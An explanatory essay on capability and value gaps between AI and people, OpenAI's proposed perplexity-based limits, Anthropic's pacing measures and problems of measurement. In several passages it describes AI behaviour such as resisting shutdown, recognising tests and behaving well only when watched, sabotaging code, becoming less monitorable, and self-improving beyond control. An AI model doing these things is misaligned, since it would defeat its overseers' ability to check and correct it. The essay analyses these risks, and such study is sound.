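# Can AI Be Kept Within a Safe Distance of Human Intelligence and Values?

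## What separates an AI from humans, and why might a large gap be dangerous?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some kinds of mental work better than any person, and several companies are trying to extend that lead to nearly all of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some researchers think people should stop well short of that point, or at least approach it slowly, and in November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, endorsed a version of this idea. They ask how much smarter than people, and how different from them, an AI system can become before people no longer decide their own future.

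An AI system can be distant from people in its abilities, its goals and how it thinks. The capability gap is how far a system exceeds people at mental work, whether in quality, speed or the number of copies running. The value gap is how far its goals differ from what people want. The third kind of distance concerns how a system reaches its results and whether a person can follow the process.

These distances can vary independently. A top chess program is far better than any human player, and no human can follow all of its calculations, but nobody fears it because it only plays chess. A fraudster's chatbot of middling ability may pursue something its victims would hate, but banks and police have long experience with adversaries at that level. The worry is about broadly capable systems that are far from humans in all these respects at once.

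### How a language model gets its abilities and its aims

Most of the present argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical structure containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. As the physicist Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), developers feed the model text in small pieces called tokens and score how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), called the training compute, was about 10^25 to 10^26 for the leading models of early 2025. Aguirre estimates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would need around a billion years to match it.

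Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for giving answers that people prefer or for completing tasks correctly. Once trained, the model can use extra computation on a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, which is called test-time reasoning. Developers also connect models to search engines and other programs, let them take actions as "agents", and run many copies of the same model at once.

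A model's abilities and aims come out of training rather than being written in line by line, and nobody can read them off the weights. Researchers can read the reasoning that a model writes out, but they may be losing this source of information. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that advanced models may do more of their computation without showing it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI reports that monitorability, or how well people or their tools can tell what a model is doing and why, has fallen as capability has risen.

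Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Aguirre divides the job into finding out what "we" want, building systems that regularly act on it, and building systems that care about it rather than act as if they do. The last part is the hardest to confirm, because a system that cares and one that only performs well under observation can behave identically for a long time. "We" is also ambiguous, since a system could be loyal to its user, or it could serve humanity at large and refuse some of its user's orders. The size of the value gap depends on which is meant.

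### Speed, numbers and quality

The capability gap also involves more than one quantity. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. An engineer's mind running at a thousand times the normal rate would get through a year of thought in under nine hours, and a colleague's ten-minute reply would seem to take a week. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, such as ten thousand copies of one competent programmer, each writing and testing a different part of an operating system. It does best on work that splits into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do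 at all, just as no chimpanzee can follow a proof in algebra, however much time or however many companions it has.

A limit only on how well an AI reasons would leave most of the capability gap open. If a law forbade any system to reason better than the best human scientist, a developer could still legally run the equivalent of that scientist at a thousand times human speed, or in a million copies. The developer could also assign these systems to AI research, where they might discover how to build the better reasoner that the law forbade. Bostrom describes this possibility by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. The three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) are directly good at different tasks, but each could eventually produce the others, so indirectly they can all do the same things. He also saw a good deal of room for machines to surpass humans in all three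 forms. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster, the number a system can use isn't limited by the size of a skull, and owners can copy and edit software at will.

Phil Goetz, in a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, thought that sheer numbers would add very little. He estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of journals (and, he guessed, of scientists) rose by about as much, which would leave the total number of advances roughly unchanged. Others replied that earlier scientists had simply made the easy discoveries. Goetz had not put his analysis online, and human scientists cannot copy one another's memories, as some kinds of AI could, so his estimate is weak evidence about machines. It is still a reason not to assume that a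 million copies would do a million times the work. Greater speed avoids this problem, since a single fast mind has nobody to coordinate with.

### From a gap to a danger

The case that a large gap is dangerous rests on four premises:

1. When the aims of two parties conflict, the more capable party decides the outcome.
2. The aims of AI systems may conflict with those of people.
3. People cannot reliably check or correct a system that they do not understand.
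4. A system more capable than its designers can design a still more capable successor, so the gap may widen by itself.

The best-known illustration of the premise about conflict comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in a Cato Institute review, he recalls that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that became human. Gorillas now survive only as far as people allow it. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book, Bostrom (2009) attributes humans' dominant position to the human brain and the social organisation and technology it made possible. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) states the mechanism more exactly, defining power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. On that definition, a sufficiently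 capable party whose objectives differ from those of others can prevail without being hostile.

The comparison with gorillas is limited because gorillas did not design humans, choose what humans would want or test them first, whereas people can do all of this with AI. It shows how little say the weaker party has once the gap is large and the aims differ, but not that an AI's aims will differ from human aims.

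Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, also attacks the premise, arguing that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, and that this has done them no good. The answer works, but measuring intelligence remains a problem. Russell himself holds that no single scale of intelligence fits AI, and Aguirre adds that people differ so much from one another that there is no "human level". An AI can be dangerous even if its intelligence can't be measured, but a limit on how much smarter than people it may be requires a measure. A more practical objection comes from anyone who thinks that power comes from money, machinery and permissions rather than from intelligence. They reject the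 premise about conflict and will want to limit those things instead.

The usual explanation for why an AI's aims might conflict with human aims starts from what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In Russell's example, a self-driving car does not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it gets better at driving. He then argues that people cannot specify everything they care about, so a machine that pursues a fixed objective will sacrifice whatever they left out.

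Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds one in. Russell replies that a machine needs no such instinct to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve any objective once it is off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert society without understanding the harm it was doing. Russell agrees that the program would understand the harm, but points out that its objective may give that harm no weight.

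Russell's replies are convincing for a machine that optimises a fixed objective. Experiments are needed to show whether they also apply to language models, whose aims emerge less tidily from training. Russell's own remedy is to have machines treat human preferences as unknown and learn about them from what people do, rather than to limit their intelligence. He and his colleagues showed that, in a formal model of this arrangement, a robot that is unsure what its user wants never has a reason to prevent the user from switching it off. If that could be made to work in practice, the value gap would stay small and the capability gap would matter much less. Everyone who trusts in alignment is, in effect, disputing the premise about conflicting aims.

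An AI far more capable than humans could be hard to check even if it has no bad aims. Aguirre asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict, and uses chess in a footnote to show why prediction fails. Anyone who could predict a top chess program's moves could play as well as the program. This is harmless in chess because people know the program will only play chess, but they may be unable to foresee even what kind of thing a general system will do.

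A common objection to this premise is that people can always switch a machine off. Russell compares this to saying that one can beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, by just putting stones on the right squares. His comparison assumes a machine that can foresee the attempt and prevent it. The switch works against a less capable machine, which is one reason to want the gap to stay small. Work on scalable oversight, which develops methods for weaker judges to supervise stronger systems, challenges the premise more directly. A judge can check a system without being able to predict it, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Researchers have begun to measure how far this holds as the gap grows.

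Even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. People would have no way to confirm that such a system was aligned. An aligned system would presumably hand back control whenever people wanted it, but they might stop wanting it. This could happen without any conflict between human and machine aims. Russell illustrates it with E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which machines run everything and people slowly lose the ability to run anything.

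The idea that the gap may widen by itself goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965) considers a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" follow an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, in a line that Gizmodo reprints. Quotations often omit Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good still supported the project, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

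Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If each generation of machines designs a successor 50% more capable than itself, capability grows about 58-fold in ten generations. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the gain halves each time from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, capability levels off at about 2.4 times where it started. Good's argument shows that a feedback loop exists, but not which of these cases describes it.

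Parts of the loop are already running. Fortune (2026) reported in September that AI agents at OpenAI had taken over much of the troubleshooting for its researchers, and that the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. People still set the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it would not be long before models could improve themselves without human intervention, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute review, Russell writes that if an intelligence explosion began before people had learned to control machines only slightly more capable than themselves, there would be no time left to learn. Those who hope to raise human ability can accept all of this and dispute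 only the assumption that human ability will stay the same.

### Proposals for a limit

As Russell notes, the society in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) bans intelligent machines outright. Proposals for partial limits came with modern AI. Bostrom's 2014 book discussed "stunting", which means deliberately restricting a system's mental faculties or the information it receives. In 2018 Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy proposed "artificial stupidity", or building human mental limits into machines. In 2023 the company Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation, its plan to build AI from understood parts that reason as people do and stay near human ability. Other authors that year called for caps on training compute, which are absolute limits because they fix a quantity without comparing AI to people. In 2025 Aguirre called for caps on the computation used to run systems as well as to train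 them. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a relative limit on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people.

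## What limit did OpenAI propose in November 2026?

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published internal measurements of its models' progress and an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which gives a technical argument for a shared limit on development. Eight days later Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which adds a claim about how far people should let machines outgrow them. A reader can accept Pachocki's argument without accepting this claim.

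### Pachocki's case for a shared threshold

Pachocki starts from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Later methods such as reinforcement learning draw out abilities that the model already has in latent form. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining and are tracked by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). On a logarithmic scale, the score for OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to below 0.8. OpenAI's researchers had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results. Nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score.

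Pachocki thinks research on pretraining could change just as suddenly, perhaps as soon as 2027. AI would then be improving the process that produces new abilities. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but not fast enough for developers to use the full acceleration safely. He also expects more "transformative capabilities" once models score about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be and admits that developers may not be testing for them. He expects existing audits to work less well at that point, partly because models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

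He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other metrics, and on what they must achieve before anyone goes past it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out and look for signs of misconduct. He also wants common rules for evaluating the new models and for attacking each model's safety case, which is the developer's argument that the model is safe. He wants those rules in place by the time anyone first uses the models.

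Boaz Barak, also at OpenAI, summarized the argument as a loop in a post that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In this loop, clever ideas lower a model's score, a lower score means a better model, and better models have more clever ideas. Barak thinks it unwise to speed through the loop to the point where models exceed people's ability to monitor, align and control them.

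The argument's main strength is that it does not require anyone to predict a particular danger. Its weakest step is from mathematics to AI research, because a mathematician can check a proof on paper, whereas a new idea about pretraining usually needs an experiment. Pachocki grants this, but replies that researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years. His data give only modest support so far, since he attributes most of the steep improvement in 2026 to long-term research and computing investments and a smaller part to automation. Mowshowitz adds that the score and the mathematics may simply have improved at the same time, as everything else did. There is still a case for a threshold, but the 2027 date is a guess.

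### The relative limit and the safeguards rule

Altman and Brockman propose two principles for the whole industry. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." In a post on X that NDTV Profit reproduces, Altman explains that these limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow. The second is that a developer must show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each successive capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity, which they call their closest approximation of a model's IQ, together with other evaluations.

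Both men call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They justify both building it and limiting it on the grounds that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, and they ask every leading developer to make the same commitment, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

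Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because the relative limit adds nothing to the safeguards rule if it rises whenever confidence in safety rises and developers create that confidence by demonstrating safeguards. It adds something only if it also depends on people, for example on how much their abilities have grown. If a developer met every safety requirement but human ability had not grown, the safeguards rule would let it continue, while a strict relative limit might make it stop. Altman and Brockman do not make clear which they intend.

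The difference hardly matters for now, because Altman expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress first. He and Brockman therefore want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which OpenAI says has been falling as models improve. Altman also thinks society will "soon" have to decide the "very deep question" of how much smarter than people AI should be allowed to become.

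Another reason to begin there is that other safety evidence depends on monitoring. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests to show that a model will not sabotage the code it writes, and finds no sabotage. If the model can recognise a test and nobody can follow its reasoning, the same result would be expected from a harmless model and from one that behaves well only in tests. A developer that could not tell these apart would have little evidence that any other safeguard works.

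### Can a perfectly aligned system be beyond control?

Altman and Brockman defend the relative limit by claiming that even a perfectly aligned system, if it were far beyond human understanding, might be beyond human control. The proposal needs this claim. Without it, developers who had proved that their systems were aligned would have no reason to accept a ceiling. Spelled out, the argument seems to require four premises:

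1. People control a system only if they can tell what it is doing, judge whether they want it, and make it do something else.
2. People cannot judge the actions of a system far beyond their understanding.
3. Alignment makes a system pursue what people intend, but does not increase what people can understand.
4. Staying in control matters in itself, and not only as a way of getting good results.

Someone who would be happy under a wise and kind guardian will reject the last premise, and no fact about AI will change their mind. Most people probably accept the premise to some degree, for example when they prefer to run their own lives, even if they do it imperfectly.

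A more damaging reply accepts all the values in the argument. If people intend to stay in charge, a system perfectly aligned with them will keep them in charge. It will report what it is doing, explain the options in terms they can follow, wait for their decision and stop when they tell it to. A system that did otherwise would not be perfectly aligned, so on this view "perfectly aligned but beyond control" is a contradiction.

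The reply seems right as a matter of definition, but it assumes that a good enough explanation can always put people in a position to decide. Suppose a minister asks such a system to redesign a national electricity grid. The design depends on 5,000 considerations, of which the minister can weigh perhaps 20. The system has to select those 20, and a different selection would have led the minister to pick a different grid. Even if the system is entirely honest and selects the points the minister would care about most, it has still made most of the decision. The minister can veto the design but has little basis for doing so.

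Ministers already depend on engineers in much the same way. They stay in charge because they can hire a rival engineer, read an auditor's report, or dismiss the people whose grid fails. A second opinion is useful because it comes from someone who understands the subject about as well as the adviser. If AI were vastly more intelligent than humans, no person would understand the subject that well, and only another AI system could give the second opinion. The minister's control would then depend on how well scalable oversight works across such a gap.

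An aligned system could also offer only grids that human engineers could check, even if it knew of a better one. People would then keep control however intelligent the system was, so the literal claim about perfect alignment fails for such a system. But the system would be following a limit much like the one OpenAI wants, applied to its actions rather than its intelligence. People would also have to give up the better grid. A neighbouring country that accepted plans it could not understand might get cheaper electricity, and voters might then ask their own government to do the same. In that case people would have chosen to give up control, and every machine involved would have done what its users asked.

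It also matters which people control a system, since its developer may have full control while everyone else has none. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman warned in September that AI could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to it, or if power became concentrated in one person or company. A relative limit addresses the first danger but does much less about the second, because a company could dominate others with a system only moderately more capable than they are.

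The idea that alignment is not enough predates the November statement. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* had already listed human control as a separate requirement from alignment with human intent. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a commenter on *the checklist* proposed waiting perhaps five years or more between AI that transforms society and "wildly superhuman" AI, and not only because the latter might be misaligned. The commenter also doubted that anyone would solve alignment perfectly, because few research ideas for doing so looked plausible.

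If the commenter is right, the perfectly aligned system is only a thought experiment. People will face systems that may or may not be aligned, and the further those systems exceed human ability, the harder it will be to tell whether they are. This is a better argument for a limit than the one about perfect alignment, but better evidence could weaken it. If developers one day proved alignment beyond doubt, the limit could keep rising under the proposal, because confidence in safety would be complete. Yet Altman and Brockman say that people would need a limit even then. To be consistent, they would have to count people's understanding of a system as part of its safety, or let the limit rise only with human ability.

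### What the proposal leaves open

Altman describes the proposal as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not propose that range as the limit.

It is also unclear how anyone would compute "relative to people". The comparison could be with an average adult, the best expert in each field or a whole research institute. More importantly, the people in the comparison might or might not be using AI themselves. Suppose the rule allows AI to be twice as capable as the best human team, and a new model makes such teams 50% more capable. If the assisted teams count as "people", the permitted level of AI also rises by 50%, so each new model would help to justify the next even though nobody's unaided understanding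 has improved.

Perplexity does not solve this problem, because it does not compare models with people. Pachocki's figures show how well the models predict text from OpenAI's internal codebase, and nobody can tell from a score of 0.70 on that test how far a model exceeds a good programmer. A perplexity threshold would therefore be an absolute limit, and somebody would still have to work out what it meant in human terms. It would also miss the parts of the capability gap that come from speed and from running many copies. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses the large gains from letting a model reason step by step.

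The proposal does not specify who would judge a developer's evidence, or what penalty a developer would face for crossing the line without any. Altman leaves the larger question to "society". In an earlier statement, he, Brockman and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wanted the public to set the limits and goals of such systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. The nearest thing to a forum that Altman mentioned in November was the White House accord, in which AI companies had agreed to establish safety standards. He thought a discussion of perplexity could contribute to that work.

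### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI says it often makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. As an example, it cites September 2026, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so it could do safety and security work, at a "real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman use the episode to argue for common standards, which would let a cautious developer slow down without falling behind competitors.

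An agreed threshold would have fixed the stopping point in advance and applied to competitors as well. The pause does show that a leading company can stop for a time without an agreement. It also shows why a company might hesitate to do so again, since by OpenAI's account it took on the burden of pausing without knowing whether its competitors were being as careful.

### Anthropic's delay and its speed limit

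Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it also slowed down without waiting for an agreement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 30 November, hours before OpenAI's statement, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The essay was a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) had argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He also warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months with a persistent network of hijacked computers, as Trent (2026) recounts in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Altman had agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

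In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wants to slow down enough to do so. Anthropic therefore postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which he insists that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

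Anthropic will postpone the training further if its safety work is not good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continue in the meantime. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work.

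Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait longer, for 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. La Nación reported in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* that he compares this to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is aimed at full recursive self-improvement, in which models design their successors without human involvement. It would give researchers time to study each model before it helps build another.

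The wait limits how fast the capability gap grows, but not how large it becomes. In the earlier example, each generation of AI is 50% more capable than the last. If training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year and a gain of roughly 38,000-fold. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six generations a year and a gain of 5-fold to 11-fold. Even at this slower pace, a few years would leave people far behind.

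The rest of Amodei's programme comes closer to OpenAI's safeguards rule. He wants the law to require:

- risk assessments when a developer starts training a leading model or begins using it internally, as well as on release;
- tests and audits by the government or by bodies it approves;
- independent evaluators inside the companies, with nearly the same access as employees;
- safety and security standards that become stricter at set levels of capability, with officials able to block the training or use of a model that falls short.

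This partly answers the questions about judges and penalties that OpenAI left open. But Amodei's thresholds don't compare systems with people, so a system could go as far beyond human understanding as its developer liked, provided it met the standard for its level.

Commentators disagree about how much Anthropic's own measures prove. The technology blog Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that no outsider saw the original schedule or can confirm the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in October, before its shares began trading, that it had put off pretraining by more than a month. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the post by StanislavKrym, thought that reassigning researchers from capabilities to safety made the package a bigger sacrifice than a delay alone. He is probably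 right, but outsiders would need some way to check the schedule before they could rely on it.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the legislation but doubts it would be strong enough to constrain companies. He argues that a company could comply on paper by writing a risk report with little in it, and that the evaluators already working inside AI companies have not received the full employee-like access they were promised. He also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would not apply then, so his answer would show how much of his opposition to such a pause depends on that worry.

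### Replies from researchers, rivals and politicians

Researchers outside OpenAI mostly welcomed the perplexity figures but reserved judgement on the limit. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, called perplexity a natural quantity to track and build limits around. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki says much the same, but the lack of such predictions makes it difficult to choose a safe score in advance.

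Among OpenAI's competitors, Microsoft gave the clearest support. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which Microsoft tested on the same private data with OpenAI's permission. Anthropic had published no comparable figure, and Mowshowitz suggested that US securities law might prevent it from doing so until 14 December because it had only just listed its shares. He also pointed out that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, Amodei's call to pace the frontier does not describe the company's own development or release schedule. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

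Others in the industry suspected an attempt to shut out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but had not discussed aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also feared that rules only large companies could afford to follow would protect those companies. Trent had made a similar complaint in September. The suspicion is reasonable, since a limit on the most advanced models would hold back companies trying to overtake the leaders. But a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs, so the suspicion does not show that the limit is a bad idea.

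Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans in Washington had followed President Trump in dismissing calls for regulation. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders had backed legislation on AI, but they could expect little support from the White House.

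## Can the difference in intelligence be measured?

A rule about how much smarter than people an AI system may become needs a way to measure the difference. OpenAI suggests starting from perplexity, the most exact measure available, but perplexity does not compare AI systems with people. Most measures that do make this comparison show how far a system still falls short of human ability, and they stop working at about the point where a limit would begin to matter.

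### How perplexity works

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To compute its perplexity, a researcher runs it over a text of t tokens, notes the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and calculates

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₜ) / t )

Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has a perplexity of about 2.83.

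Pachocki's figures are logarithms of perplexity. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and the score of 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems corresponds to about 2.1. So a small difference in score can accompany a very large difference in what models can do.

Perplexity has several advantages as a measure. It falls whenever a model gives the correct token a slightly higher probability, while a pass-or-fail exam shows no progress until the model gets a question right. It is also hard to max out. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki points out that models had largely maxed out GPT-3-era benchmarks by the time of GPT-4. Perplexity also improves fairly regularly as models grow. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy compared 13 models that use all their weights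 for every token and found that having ten times as many weights was associated with roughly half the perplexity. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to training compute as a basis for limits, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

### Where the score misleads

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each developer has its own tokeniser, a program that cuts text into tokens, and smaller tokens are easier to predict. For example, "peare" is easy to predict after "Shakes". Taylor and McCoy ran models from five families on the same text, which the Mixtral models' tokeniser cut into 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's did. When they spread one Mixtral model's total prediction error over Llama's number of tokens, its perplexity rose 21.6%, from 4.10 to 4.99. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, a 13.8% difference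 in the number of tokens would turn 0.76 into about 0.86, most of the way back to GPT-4's 0.91.

Microsoft's Suleyman suggests a fairly simple remedy for this problem, which is to report bits per byte. This measure divides the prediction error by the length of the raw text, so it does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. OpenAI's series may need a similar correction, since Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its graph does not account for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of test text is small.

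Choosing the test text is a harder problem. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained mainly on medical papers might predict that code badly and still be very capable. Developers could agree on a shared test, but a company close to the limit would want a worse score. It could get one by leaving text like the test's out of its training data, perhaps with little loss of ability elsewhere.

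Perplexity also doesn't measure what developers add after pretraining, such as test-time reasoning. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own graph, though they are almost three years apart. Over that period, the length of programming task that OpenAI's models could complete grew from about four minutes to about six hours, according to METR figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed all of this progress.

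Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that it has an unknown floor. Part of any text is unpredictable even in principle, so the score cannot reach zero. As models approach the floor, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Suppose a model improves from 0.70 to 0.68. If the floor is 0.30, it has removed 5% of the removable error, but if the floor is 0.60, it has removed 20%. Nobody knows which floor is closer to the truth, so nobody can say how big a step the last 0.02 before a limit would be.

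Averaging can hide errors as well. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that copy strings of digits. They proved that if a model of a common type copies one endless string with complete confidence, there are other strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. For example, if a string has 999 zeros followed by a one, the model may predict another zero at the end and give the one a probability of only 1 in 1,000. Its log-perplexity is still only about 0.007, because it predicted the other 999 digits almost perfectly. They saw this pattern in a small model they had trained and, less cleanly, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

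Veličković and colleagues also show that the less accurate of two models can have the better perplexity. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% sure has a log-perplexity of 0.69. A model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% sure has a log-perplexity of 0.50, and lower is better. These cases are artificial and do little to undermine a trend that has held over several generations of models. But enforcing a threshold would require reading much into small differences between models, and these cases are a reason not to do that.

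### People are worse at prediction than small models

Even a flawless perplexity score would not show how a model compares with people, because people are very bad at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed each token in passages of web text before seeing it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's weights beat every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, did no better than the rest. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, so unfamiliar tokens may explain part of it.

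Perplexity itself was harder to measure, because no one can give probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed people two candidates, the true next token and one suggested by a small version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each was. From 1,640 such answers, they estimated that human perplexity was higher, and so worse, than that of the small GPT-2. The estimate is rough because some participants found the scoring confusing, answers were limited to 11 levels of confidence, and people who are bad at expressing uncertainty in numbers score worse. An earlier, widely cited estimate that people were well ahead of GPT-3 came from asking people how human some sentences sounded and extrapolating a curve far beyond the data.

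*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that models may predict text better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that they could still be poor at planning. This seems right, and it makes perplexity even less suitable for comparing models with people. GPT-2 (2019) wrote much less coherently than people but already had better perplexity. A law that forbade models to predict text better than people would have banned it. If the law instead allowed models to be "twice as good" as people at prediction, meeting that limit would not show whether people could keep control of them.

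### Measures that refer to people

To measure a model's time horizon, METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. If a model completes nearly all the tasks that take people ten minutes, half of those that take four hours and hardly any that take three days, its 50% time horizon is four hours.

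METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

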